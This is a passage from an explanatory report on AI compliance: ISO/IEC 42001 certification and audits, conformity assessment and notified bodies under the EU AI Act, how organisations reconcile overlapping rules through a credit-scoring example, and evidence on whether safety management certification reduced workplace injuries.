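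If a scoring tool unlawfully discriminates against loan applicants, EU rules would require the provider to report the breach of fundamental rights within 15 days, but California's and New York's rules on critical safety incidents would not apply.

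## Who checks conformity, and can one audit serve several standards?

Who checks conformity depends on the rules. Certification bodies audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. Under the AI Act, most providers of systems listed as high-risk uses will assess their own conformity, while notified bodies will assess some biometric systems and many regulated products. One audit team can cover several management standards together, but it must still check every requirement of each, and the combined audit can be at most a fifth shorter than separate audits.

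### Who checks the certifiers

A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, assesses whether certification bodies are competent and impartial. According to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF, 2023), accreditation bodies also evaluate one another and recognise each other's results. A certificate from an accredited body in Germany should therefore also count in Japan.

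Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1 for every kind of management system. It bars them from advising a client on the system they will audit and requires someone outside the audit team to decide whether to issue the certificate. The client still chooses and pays its certifier, a conflict of interest that researchers have studied in other fields.

For AI, certification bodies also follow ISO/IEC 42006, which sets additional requirements for those that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links its competence criteria for certifiers' staff to how new the market is. An auditor who knows document control well may not be able to tell whether a company has tested a scoring model properly.

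These rules came after the first certificates. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024, eight months before ISO/IEC 42006 appeared. Until then, accreditation bodies had no finished international standard for what an AI auditor should know, though that alone does not make the early certificates invalid.

A firm can also sell certificates without accreditation, or with accreditation for a different standard. European Accreditation's *Applicability of IAF MD11* describes a certification body that audits clients on quality and environmental management but is accredited only for quality. A customer should check that the certifier's accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001.

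Nobody appears to publish a count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, accredited or not. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives totals for 16 standards, including 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, but leaves out ISO/IEC 42001. This makes it hard to verify claims about how widely companies have adopted the standard or how many certificates lack accreditation.

### From the first audit to renewal

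Certification has two stages. In stage one, the auditors read the company's documents, confirm the scope and judge whether it is ready for stage two. In stage two, they interview staff and examine records to see whether people follow the procedures. For the company that sells a credit-scoring tool to banks, stage one would show whether it has a procedure for assessing the tool's impact on applicants, and stage two would show whether anyone used it before the last release.

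If the auditors find a major failure, the company must correct it before it receives the certificate. For a minor failure, the auditors can accept a plan to correct it.

The yearly surveillance audits check only part of the system, and a fuller audit before the three-year certificate expires starts the next cycle. AWS completed its first yearly audit in November 2025 with no findings, which means the auditors found no failures in the sample they examined. According to ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, IAF's rules for companies with several locations allow auditors to visit only some of them.

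### What the certificate covers

The scope statement names the activities, products or locations that the auditors examined. The 2024 AWS certificate covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to general-purpose models; Amazon Q Business, a workplace assistant; a tool that extracts text from documents; and a tool that transcribes speech. Customers of other Amazon AI services could not rely on that certificate. A bank that built a scoring tool on Bedrock could not rely on it for that tool either, since the tool would be the bank's own product.

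Within the scope, the statement of applicability determines which Annex A controls the auditors check. Suppose two companies sell scoring tools and have certificates with the same scope. One trains its own model and includes all the controls on data. The other buys a trained model and excludes the control on preparing data, on the grounds that its supplier does this work. The auditors check how the first company prepares its data, but at the second they only check whether the reason for the exclusion is sound.

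The two certificates could look identical. A bank choosing between the tools would need both statements, which companies do not usually publish. The bank should check the reasons for each exclusion. It should also check the date of each statement, because a company can revise its statement between audits.

### One audit for several standards

A bank that wants certificates for information security (ISO/IEC 27001) and AI can ask one team to audit both together. Because the two standards have the same clause structure, the auditors can examine document control, internal audits and management reviews once. They also need only one opening meeting, one closing meeting and one report.

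IAF limits how much time a combined audit may save. The certification body calculates the audit time for each standard separately and adds the results. It can then reduce the total by up to 20 per cent, or increase it if the audit is unusually complex.

The reduction depends on two percentages. One measures how far the organisation has merged its management systems, for example by using the same documents, policies and internal audits. The other measures how many of the standards each auditor is qualified to audit:

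ability = 100 × [(X₁ − 1) + (X₂ − 1) + … + (Xₙ − 1)] / [Z × (Y − 1)]

X is the number of relevant standards each auditor is qualified for, Y is the number of standards in the audit, and Z is the number of auditors. IAF's chart converts the two percentages into a reduction in steps of five points, and the lower percentage sets the limit. If no auditor is qualified for more than one standard, even a fully merged system gets no reduction.

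Suppose the security audit would take 12 days and the AI audit 8 days, and the bank has merged its systems almost completely.

| Team of two auditors | Ability | Largest reduction | Audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each qualified for one standard | 0% | 0% | 20 days |
| One qualified for both, the other for one | 50% | 10% | 18 days |
| Both qualified for both | 100% | 20% | 16 days |

The bank pays for at most four fewer audit days. Its employees may save more time than that, because they prepare one set of records and answer shared questions once, but IAF's figure does not measure their time.

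The 20 per cent can come on top of other reductions. European Accreditation's *Maximum reduction of audit time* discusses an audit total that IAF's rules for single standards have already cut by up to 30 per cent. IAF applies those rules before it adds the audits together, so its wording seems to allow both cuts. An ISO 9001 audit with both cuts in full would take 56 per cent of its normal time (0.7 × 0.8), leaving auditors much less time for close examination.

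Although the visit is shorter, the auditors must still audit every applicable requirement of each standard and link each finding to the standard it concerns. One failure can also put both certificates at risk. If the auditors found that the bank's internal audits were a formality, they would have to consider the effect on its AI certificate as well as its security certificate. If the certification body suspended one certificate, it would have to investigate whether the other could remain in force.

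### Who checks under the AI Act

The AI Act requires no outside assessor for most systems on its list of high-risk uses. Article 43 prescribes internal control, a procedure set out in Annex VI, for credit scoring, recruitment, education and every other area on the list except biometrics. The provider checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, that its technical documentation shows the system complies with the requirements, and that its design process and monitoring after sale match the documentation. It then signs the EU declaration of conformity and takes legal responsibility for it.

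The Act treats biometric systems more strictly, covering those that identify people remotely, sort them by sensitive characteristics or recognise their emotions. Their providers may use internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's common specifications, in full. Otherwise a notified body must assess both the quality management system and the technical documentation under Annex VII.

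| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Longest validity of a notified body's certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, recruitment and other non-biometric uses on the list | The provider | No certificate |
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards applied in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | Four years |
| Biometrics, without them | A notified body | Four years |
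| AI in products under Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product law requires | Five years |

If a system in the third row is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

The harmonised standards for AI systems were still in draft in October 2026, so a biometrics provider could not have used internal control, however good its own tests were. If the standards are late again, more providers will need a notified body when the rules begin to apply in December 2027.

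The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses. According to Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, it must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity, so a shortage of assessors is a legal reason to keep self-assessment.

Under the 2026 amendments, if a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office will generally supervise the system, and the Commission will be responsible for any outside assessment before sale. The Commission must delegate this work to notified bodies, which the provider pays directly.

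### Products that already need an assessment

The AI Act provides that, for a regulated product, the assessment under product law also covers the Act's requirements. The manufacturer signs a single declaration of conformity for all the EU laws that apply.

Some product laws, such as EU toy law, let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The European Union made clear in the amended Article 43 of its AI Act that a manufacturer does not have to choose an outside assessment just because its product contains high-risk AI.

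Suppose a company makes a ride-on toy car that uses AI to brake before obstacles. Toy law allows the company to assess the car itself if toy safety standards cover all the car's risks. Because the car uses AI, the company may do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Until those exist, it will need a notified body. A manufacturer could argue that the amendment's broader wording exempts it from this condition, but the condition is explicit, so relying on that argument would be risky.

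### Finding enough notified bodies

An organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to the notifying authority in its country. It must be independent of the providers it assesses, offer no consultancy that could compromise its judgement, carry liability insurance and employ people who understand AI, data and the law. If the application is supported by an accreditation certificate, the Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object instead of two months.

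Many bodies seeking designation under the AI Act already assess products under other EU laws. The 2026 amendments allow them to submit one application and undergo one assessment for designation under both the AI Act and the product law, but only where the product law provides for such a procedure. A body designated for both medical devices and lifts applies only once under the AI Act, and the new designation covers both product types.

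Article 43 also lets existing product assessors assess high-risk AI before they are designated under the AI Act, if the authority has already checked their independence, integrity and expertise as part of their existing designation. Expertise may be the hardest of these to show, because the Act expects knowledge of the relevant types of AI, which an authority may not have examined when it approved an assessor of lifts. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

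The amended law does not settle what happens to a body that has applied on time but is still waiting for its new designation. Article 43 sets a deadline only for the application, but the law's introductory text describes the temporary power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. If the power ends then, a body without its new designation could not assess AI in products when the rules for such AI start to apply on 2 August 2028. A manufacturer should ask its notified body when it plans to apply, and not assume the current arrangement will continue.

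No published count of the bodies designated to assess conformity under the AI Act appears to exist. A country has to name a notifying authority before it can designate these bodies. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, was still tracking which countries had named their authorities. The Commission plans guidelines on the designation procedure.

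RAPS reports that new EU rules will set time limits for notified bodies' medical device assessments from 25 February 2027 and require the bodies to publish annual reports from 2028. These reports could show whether assessors are keeping up, though only for devices.

### A self-assessment from start to finish

Because most providers of listed systems will assess themselves, it matters how well self-assessment works. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried it on RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's facial expressions. They used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue works like a long questionnaire on fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They had time to cover only reliability and fairness,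 although other subjects also carried medium risk.

They could not repair the original software because its developers had abandoned it, so they built a close copy. The copy sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right about 54 per cent of the time. Testing then revealed a weakness that the documents had not shown. The model gave its chosen emotion a probability of only about 27 per cent, close to the 25 per cent it would give each emotion if it had no information. The training images also came with no information on age, gender or race, so nobody could test for fairness.

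The researchers built a larger model, added a third collection of images and used another AI tool to estimate each person's age, gender and race.

| Measure | First model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence in its answers | 27% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy by gender | No data | 69.8% for women, 66.2% for men |
| Accuracy by race | No data | Nearly 70% for Caucasian, 67% for Asian and 62% for African-American people |
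| Accuracy by age | No data | Over 68% up to age 69, 45.6% from age 70 |

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the improved model met the catalogue's criteria for both subjects, but some of the results support a less favourable judgement. Accuracy for people aged 70 or over was well below the 60 per cent minimum set for the model as a whole. The researchers accepted this because they could not find more images of older people, who were not the installation's main audience. They also treated higher confidence as an improvement, but a reliable model's confidence should roughly match its accuracy, and the new model's was about ten points too high. Part of the rise in accuracy may come from testing the two models on different images.

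An outside assessor might have questioned these points. The lack of that scrutiny is the main weakness of self-assessment, and Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that independent certification would add validation. The exercise was still useful because it led them to improve the model and write the documentation as they worked. It also suggests a limit of management system audits, which rely heavily on documents. An auditor who read only the original accuracy figures would probably have missed the low confidence too.

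The legal obstacle is larger, because the Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard. A company selling this system under the high-risk rules would need a notified body unless harmonised standards were ready and the company had applied them in full.

### What each document proves

| Document | Who issues it | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An accredited certification body | The management system met the standard within the stated scope | Whether any one AI system is accurate, fair or lawful |
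| Unaccredited certificate | Any firm | The firm judged that the system met the standard | Whether the firm was competent and impartial |
| Statement of applicability | The organisation | Which controls it says it needs, and why | Whether the controls work |
| Annex VII certificate | A notified body | The documentation and quality system for an AI system met the Act's requirements | Problems that appear in use or after later changes |
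| EU declaration of conformity | The provider | The provider takes legal responsibility for the system | Whether anyone else checked it |

An auditor can use another auditor's work as evidence. ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows a certification body to take account of another body's audits if it obtains enough evidence, such as the reports and records of corrections, and justifies any change to its own audit plan. Someone auditing a bank against ISO/IEC 42001 could therefore read a recent ISO/IEC 27001 report and spend less time on document control. The report would not help with the bank's AI impact assessments, because the security auditor had no reason to examine them.

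A notified body can read an ISO/IEC 42001 audit report to learn how a biometrics provider manages testing and data, but it must reach its own conclusions on Article 17 and the system's documentation. An ISO auditor could treat a notified body's approval as good evidence of how the provider develops that one system, but would still have to sample any other AI systems covered by the ISO certificate.

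## How do organisations close the gaps in practice?

An organisation has to decide how to handle differing requirements before an auditor or authority checks anything. It can merge the requirements into one set of controls, follow the strictest, vary its practice by country or product, document its exceptions, pass work to suppliers, wait, or leave the market. Many organisations combine several of these methods. The evidence comes mainly from interviews and organisations' accounts of their own work, and no study appears to have compared the methods.

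### What companies told interviewers

Researchers interviewed European organisations about the AI Act in two studies. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 organisations with between 5 and about 4,000 employees, in sectors including finance, healthcare, manufacturing and defence. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, held 15 interviews in September and October 2025, and a workshop with 15 participants. The second study included civil society organisations as well as companies.

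Both studies have ties to the industry. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems. Jäck works for the policy institute of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm that has invested in Mistral and Helsing, two of the companies interviewed. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the later study, and the German AI Association supported it and gave the researchers access to its networks. The companies would also gain from lighter duties and later deadlines, so their answers are good evidence of what they find difficult but weaker evidence of what compliance must cost.

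Providers told Kilian and colleagues that they expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10 to 20 per cent of the founders' or managers' time. One medical technology company estimated certification costs above €200,000, and legal technology companies estimated €200,000 to €300,000 a year. Most of the standards did not exist yet, so these figures are largely forecasts. They also don't separate the cost of overlapping rules from the cost of the AI Act itself, so they cannot show how much a company would save by merging its controls.

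Most of the companies thought that implementing a single standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001, typically takes 12 months, even with outside help. *Making digital regulation work*, a study summary on the OECD's AI policy website, gives 6 to 12 months. Multiplying either figure by the roughly 35 standards then planned would overstate the total time, because a company can work on several at once and needs only those that apply to its product.

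Experience with sector law helped some companies. Larger healthcare organisations could build on their work under medical device law, while education companies with no such background struggled to interpret the requirements. But one healthcare provider that knew its imaging tools fell under device law was unsure what would happen when it added language processing. A financial technology start-up expected national authorities to interpret the requirements differently from one another, as they had with the EU's payment services directive.

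### One control library

To build a control library, an organisation lists its requirements, groups those that call for the same action and writes one control for each group. It records which law or clause each control serves, who is responsible and what evidence it produces. When a law changes, the organisation can use these records to find the controls it has to update. The twelve controls that Butt and colleagues wrote for transport systems form such a library.

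Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025), in *The Unified Control Framework*, describe a general version for companies. They work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. The framework connects 50 risk scenarios, from toxic content to dependence on a single vendor, with 42 controls and a library of legal requirements in simplified language. Each control addresses about four scenarios on average. The control for adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system fail, addresses eight.

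The controls are fairly abstract, so a company adds tasks to suit each law and use. Eisenberg and colleagues give the example of a control on fairness testing. A company subject to New York City's law on automated hiring tools must calculate unequal impact, so it adds that calculation to the control's tasks. A company outside the city can use the same control without that task.

The researchers began with more than 100 controls, at least one for each risk, and merged them into 41. These matched 13 of the 14 requirements they counted in Colorado's 2024 AI act. The exception was a deployer's duty to disclose discrimination it discovers, so they added a 42nd control on responding to incidents.

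The Colorado exercise suggests that a library can cover a new law with little change. But it involved only one law, which the state has since replaced, and the researchers judged the matches themselves. Their other checks relied mainly on interviews with colleagues. They acknowledge that they did not measure how much the controls reduce risk, and that no independent party has assessed whether a company using the framework complies with the law.

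A control library's main weakness is that it can look complete while nobody carries out the controls. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), which proposes a complementary method for verifying who holds authority, criticises the Unified Control Framework for this. Suppose a bank assigns a monthly check of refused loans to a team that it later disbands. The library would still show a control linked to the right article of the AI Act, and an auditor would discover the problem only by asking for last month's results.

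Running the library also takes time. Eisenberg and colleagues note that employees often read a task in the governance software, complete it in another system and then return to report the evidence. Software can automate some of this, but someone still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

### Extending the systems a company already has

A company with certified management systems can extend them instead of building a new one. TVS Supply Chain Solutions, a logistics company, did this for ISO/IEC 42001 after building Sidekick, an assistant that answers employees' questions from company documents. *TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's UK business compared the standard with its existing systems for information security, quality, health and safety, business continuity and environmental management.

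The comparison identified three areas to focus on, and the company began work on each.

| Area | Clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 6.1 and 8 | Collected research on AI risks in a database that employees can search |
| Monitoring and measurement | 9.1 and 9.2 | Began tracking the number of messages and users, response times and messages per session |
| Continual improvement | 9.3 and 10 | Set up periodic interviews with employees about the assistant |

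The company's focus areas did not include leadership, roles, objectives or training. Leaving these out saves work, but an existing information security policy would not meet clause 5.2, which requires a policy on AI. The company did focus on internal audits and management reviews. The shared clause structure should make these among the easiest parts to reuse, but an existing procedure is evidently not enough if the people running it have no measures for AI.

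The first metrics cover how much employees use Sidekick, but not whether its answers are wrong or harmful. The company was considering feedback channels for reporting quality and safety incidents.

Three of the paper's six authors work at the company, and the paper does not report hours saved, costs or an audit result. It also wrongly treats ISO/IEC 42001 as a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so a company that followed that reasoning could overestimate how close the mapping brings it to legal compliance.

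### The strictest rule or a common core

A company can also compare the rules on one subject, choose the strictest and apply it everywhere. Employees then learn one procedure and don't have to work out which version applies to which customer. This works well when the extra effort is small, such as running an accuracy test every six months instead of once a year.

The cost rises when a company applies high-risk requirements to systems that are not high-risk. Kilian and colleagues expect many companies to do this voluntarily, to reassure customers and reduce their liability, although they cite an assumption that only 10 to 20 per cent of AI companies in the EU develop high-risk systems. The method also fails where one rule sets a minimum and another a maximum, as with rules on keeping logs and deleting personal data.

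A company can avoid some of this cost by keeping one procedure for everyone and adding what a particular country, sector or risk level requires. Dhiman recommends a reusable set of controls for each risk level, with adjustable settings for each jurisdiction's legal details. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) proposes a similar division for the standards themselves, with general standards for processes and evidence, and sector profiles for thresholds.

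A legal technology start-up told Kilian and colleagues that it struggled to reconcile logging requirements with professional secrecy laws, which differ between member states. It could use the same log format everywhere and leave out the text of a client's question where national law protects it. But someone has to maintain each variant. A company with four products in five countries could have as many as 20 versions, and an update to the shared core might reach only some of them.

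### Recording deviations

An organisation with good reason not to follow part of a standard can record the requirement, its reason for departing from it, the measure it uses instead, the remaining risk, who accepted that risk and when it will review the decision. The statement of applicability in ISO/IEC 42001 already covers part of this for excluded controls, so the additional work is small.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but Kilian and colleagues warn that authorities enforcing product safety law have sometimes treated a departure from a standard as a sign that the product breaks the law. A provider with a dated explanation and test results is therefore in a better position than one that has to reconstruct its reasons later. However, a provider that departs from many requirements may need legal and technical opinions that cost more than following the standard.

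The main danger is that managers use the record to accept risks that are not theirs to accept. A bank's head of lending can accept possible loan losses or a departure from the NIST AI RMF, but cannot exempt the bank from the AI Act or the GDPR, or accept discrimination on an applicant's behalf. Exceptions without an end date are also a problem, because the person who approved one may have left and the reason for it may no longer apply.

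### Contracts with suppliers

A company that buys an AI model may need information that only the supplier has. It should identify what it needs, write into the contract what the supplier must deliver and when, and check that the supplier delivers it. For a model that scores applicants, the contract could require error rates for each group of applicants, notice before every update and access for auditors.

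Customers often set much vaguer requirements. Tiplu, a medical software company, told Hacker and colleagues that some tenders required a product to meet all present and future legal requirements "that may apply". A clause like this may help the buyer claim damages, but it does not specify which test results the supplier should provide.

Providers and deployers need information from each other. Jungheinrich, which makes forklifts and warehouse equipment, pointed out that a provider cannot give a deployer all the information it needs without knowing how the deployer will use the system. BMW said that a company that substantially modifies a general-purpose model may take on duties that only the original developer can fulfil, such as disclosing how well the model resists cyberattacks. A legal technology company said it had no real insight into how developers had trained open-source models. With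 these models, there may also be no supplier to sign a contract.

Contracts also depend on bargaining power, because a small company can rarely make a large model developer change its standard terms.

### Waiting for the standards

Companies postpone work because they do not want to rebuild their procedures when the final standard appears. A careful company separates the work that any standard will require from the work that depends on the final text. It can inventory its AI systems, trace its training data and keep test results now, and set a later date for the official templates.

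Banks seem to have started with inventories. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the European Central Bank found banks assessing their own compliance and listing their AI systems. Only a few had effectively adapted their data management standards to AI, although good data records take longer to create than inventories and are hard to reconstruct later.

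Some companies put off even the Act's clear requirements until there are authorities to enforce them, which Hacker and colleagues describe as "calculated non-compliance". Empion, a recruitment technology company, complained that companies that take the law seriously are at a disadvantage because they pay for compliance while others ignore the law.

Civil society interviewees objected to official delays for a different reason. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, expected authorities to be lenient at first anyway, and said a formal pause would also stop them from pursuing deliberate and serious violations.

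Even after the 2026 postponement, companies have little time to prepare. The rules on listed uses apply from December 2027, so a company that needs 12 months to implement a standard had to start by 2 December 2026, although most of the standards for AI systems were still drafts in October. If six months is enough, it can wait until June 2027. Whether waiting is reasonable therefore depends on which of the interview study's two estimates applies to the company.

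The standards could also be late again. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes disputes over working methods, participation and governance among the hundreds of experts involved. A company that waits for every standard may have no time left to implement any of them.

### Leaving the market or changing the law

Hacker and colleagues report that some companies limit or avoid high-risk AI even when they lose business by doing so. Kilian and colleagues found mobility companies that were considering countries with lighter rules and healthcare companies that saw the US as a more attractive first market. Neither group counted products that companies had withdrawn, so it is unclear how many carried out these plans.

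Instead of withdrawing a whole product, a company can sometimes remove the feature that makes it high-risk, or sell it only where it can meet the rules. The company may lose sales and its customers may lose something useful, but withdrawal can also prevent harm. If a company drops a recruitment tool because it cannot show that the tool treats older applicants fairly, the law has prevented a possible harm to those applicants.

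The other option is to ask legislators to remove the problem, usually through an industry association. Bitkom's *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, called for a 24-month delay to the high-risk rules. The EU granted 16 months for listed uses and 12 for AI in products. N26, a German online bank, told Hacker and colleagues that it would prefer the EU to build its additional AI requirements into existing banking rules. Machinery makers got a change of that kind in 2026, but most other sectors did not.

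Lobbying is slow, and companies have to prepare for the current law in the meantime. Lobbying can also add to the uncertainty that companies complain about. Michael Kolain of the digital rights organisation Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie accused large technology companies of raising last-minute objections and then using the resulting delay to argue for postponement.

### A credit-scoring system under five sets of rules

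Suppose a German bank builds its own tool for scoring loan applicants and releases it in January 2028. The bank is both provider and deployer under the AI Act. It has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and uses the NIST AI RMF to organise its risk work. It must also follow the GDPR and banking rules, including MaRisk, the German supervisor's minimum requirements for risk management.

Dhiman works through a similar case in four steps. The organisation lists and classifies the system, chooses a set of controls, decides what evidence they must produce, and then runs and improves them. His example covers ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the AI Act. Adding banking rules and the GDPR makes it easier to see where the frameworks can no longer share controls.

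The bank starts with one inventory entry that records the tool's purpose, owner, data, model version and status under each set of rules. It can then build most of its evidence around seven shared records.

| Shared record | Rules it can serve | What the bank has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry and system description | All five | The intended purpose, as the AI Act defines it |
| Risk register | All five | Separate entries for losses to the bank and harm to applicants |
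| Data record | All five | A search for bias (AI Act); legal basis and retention periods (GDPR) |
| Validation report | All except the GDPR | Results for each group of applicants (AI Act); effects on the bank's finances (banking rules) |
| Procedure for human review | All five | A way for applicants to contest an automated decision (GDPR) |
| Logs and monitoring reports | All five | A six-month minimum (AI Act); a deletion date (GDPR) |
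| Supplier file | All five | Terms for handling personal data (GDPR); an exit plan for important services (banking rules) |

These matches are a matter of judgement, but companies report similar overlaps. N26 told Hacker and colleagues that the AI Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90 per cent with the part of MaRisk on models, and that the risk management requirements match almost one to one. This is the estimate of a single bank that wanted fewer separate duties. The remaining 10 per cent could still take most of the time, since it may include testing for discrimination.

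Some items remain outside the shared records, because they have legal effect under one law or concern one applicant:

- **AI Act:** the EU declaration of conformity, CE marking, registration in the EU database, reports of serious incidents, and notification of the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).
- **GDPR:** a legal basis for decisions made entirely by the tool, and answers to applicants who ask for their data, a correction or an explanation.
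- **Banking rules:** the supervisor's permission, if the bank also uses the scores to calculate how much capital it needs.
- **ISO/IEC 42001:** the statement of applicability, and a management review that covers the AI management system.

The NIST AI RMF adds nothing to this list because it has no certificate and requires no filing. The bank's compliance with financial governance rules also counts towards its monitoring and quality management duties under the AI Act.

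### One conflict and who decides it

The bank's data team wants to check whether the tool refuses creditworthy applicants from ethnic minorities more often than others, which requires data on ethnic origin. In 2025 the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, told Hacker and colleagues that the conflict between such tests and the GDPR was a "compliance dilemma". Article 4a of the AI Act has since resolved that conflict, but the bank still has to decide whether its own test meets the article's conditions.

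The person responsible for the model should explain in writing why other data would not work for the bias test. The data protection officer advises but should not make the decision, because the GDPR requires the officer to be free of conflicts of interest. A senior manager then approves or rejects the test and signs the reasons. If the manager rejects it because the conditions are not met, the team still has to check for bias another way, such as with synthetic data.

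The data protection authority can overrule the bank, and a court can overrule the authority. The financial supervisor will probably oversee the bank's compliance with the AI Act, so the bank could hear from two authorities about the same test. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector* reports that the European Banking Authority planned to promote cooperation between financial supervisors and the authorities that enforce the AI Act. The factsheet does not name data protection authorities as part of this cooperation, so the bank should keep one written explanation that it can show to both the financial supervisor and the data protection authority.

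### Why the high-risk label stands

Suppose the tool scores 10,000 applicants a year and refuses 1,000. Employees review the refusals and reverse 60. The bank estimates that 20 creditworthy people, or 0.2 per cent of applicants, still do not get a loan. Under its own criteria, anything below 0.5 per cent is low risk. The five sets of rules lead to different conclusions about this result because each applies a different test.

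| Rules | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Is the tool's purpose on the list of high-risk uses? | Yes, so it is high-risk |
| NIST AI RMF | How much risk does the bank measure in this setting? | Low |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Does the remaining risk meet the bank's own criteria? | Yes |
| GDPR | Is the processing likely to create a high risk for people? | Yes, so the bank needs a DPIA |
| Banking rules | How much could errors cost the bank? | It depends on the size and number of the loans |

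The AI Act does not allow the bank to relabel the tool as low-risk and cancel some of the work. The Act exempts some systems on its high-risk list if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow preparatory task. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and scoring an applicant's creditworthiness is profiling.

The bank also has a practical reason to keep the label. The estimate of 20 wrongful refusals depends on safeguards that the label requires, including human review. If the bank stopped reviewing refusals because the risk was low, the 60 applicants whose refusals employees now reverse would also go without a loan. Wrongful refusals would rise from 20 to 80, or 0.8 per cent, above the bank's own limit.

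The estimate may also be wrong, because a bank can see which borrowers fail to repay but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. It has to estimate this from similar applicants who received loans. If the tool underrates people with short credit histories, the bank will have few such borrowers to learn from, and its estimate could miss the people the tool treats worst.

Dhiman therefore recommends recording all risk results side by side, so that a favourable measurement never replaces the legal classification unnoticed. The bank can still cite the low measurement when it explains why the remaining risk is acceptable under Article 9, and it can concentrate its checks on the groups with the least reliable results.

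The bank can also find risks in a system that is not on the Act's list. For example, it might use a chatbot to talk to customers who are behind on their payments. If the chatbot only answers questions, it is probably not on the list, but the bank could find that it gives vulnerable customers bad advice about their debts. The bank should then follow its own measurement and apply stricter controls than the AI Act requires.

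## Have certified management systems reduced harm in other fields?

Certified management systems have probably made workplaces safer. The best study estimates that certification cut injuries and illnesses at US workplaces by about a fifth. The evidence on environmental harm is more mixed, and no study appears to link information security certification to fewer breaches. These older standards are a useful guide to ISO/IEC 42001 because it shares their structure and certification bodies audit it under the same general rules.

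### Separating selection from effect

Certified companies can perform better than others for two reasons. Careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate (selection), or the work of earning one may make a company more careful (effect). A buyer choosing a supplier benefits from both, but a government considering compulsory certification should count only the effect, because selection disappears once every company has to be certified.

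Suppose a group of factories had 4.0 injuries a year per 100 workers before certification and 2.8 afterwards. Uncertified factories average 5.0, so the certified ones look 44 per cent safer. Researchers can instead compare them with uncertified factories that also started at 4.0. If the rate at those factories fell to 3.5 over the same years, certification explains only the difference between 3.5 and 2.8, which is 20 per cent.

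Matching with difference-in-differences can give misleading results if the certified factories made other changes at the same time, such as buying safer machines.

### Workplace injuries

OHSAS 18001 was the main international standard for managing health and safety at work until ISO 45001 replaced it. It required companies to have certain processes but did not set a maximum injury rate. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records for 1995 to 2016 with workplace-level injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. *The Future in Focus*, a podcast by the certification company LRQA, describes records from ten certification bodies covering just over 1,300 US certificates. BSI reports that the study focused on roughly 300 certified workplaces, probably because the federal survey covers only a sample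 of workplaces each year.

The researchers found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. According to Bureau Veritas, another certification company, each additional injury case was associated with a 21 per cent lower probability of adopting the standard within two years. After matching, Viswanathan and colleagues estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20 per cent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24 per cent.

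The injury figures came from a government survey, not the certifiers, which makes the result more credible. But employers fill in the survey themselves, so part of the fall could reflect less complete reporting.

A Spanish study is less encouraging. In *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019) used a national survey of managers to compare 1,898 certified companies with 3,249 uncertified ones. The table shows minor accidents, meaning those that led to time off work.

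| Sector | Share certified | Minor accidents per 1,000 employees, certified | Minor accidents per 1,000 employees, not certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 44.6% | 104.6 | 185.6 |
| Metal industry | 42.4% | 101.7 | 119.6 |
| Chemical industry | 36.9% | 42.2 | 76.6 |
| Public administration and education | 28.6% | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| All sectors | 36.8% | 54.3 | 62.4 |

Certified construction companies had 44 per cent fewer minor accidents than uncertified ones, but across all sectors the difference was 13 per cent and not statistically significant. Dangerous sectors have more certificates, which raises the average accident rate of the certified group. Certified companies in construction and chemicals were also larger, and larger companies tend to have fewer minor accidents per employee regardless of certification. After adjusting for sector and size, the researchers still found slightly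 fewer minor accidents at certified companies, but their model explained less than 5 per cent of the variation between companies.

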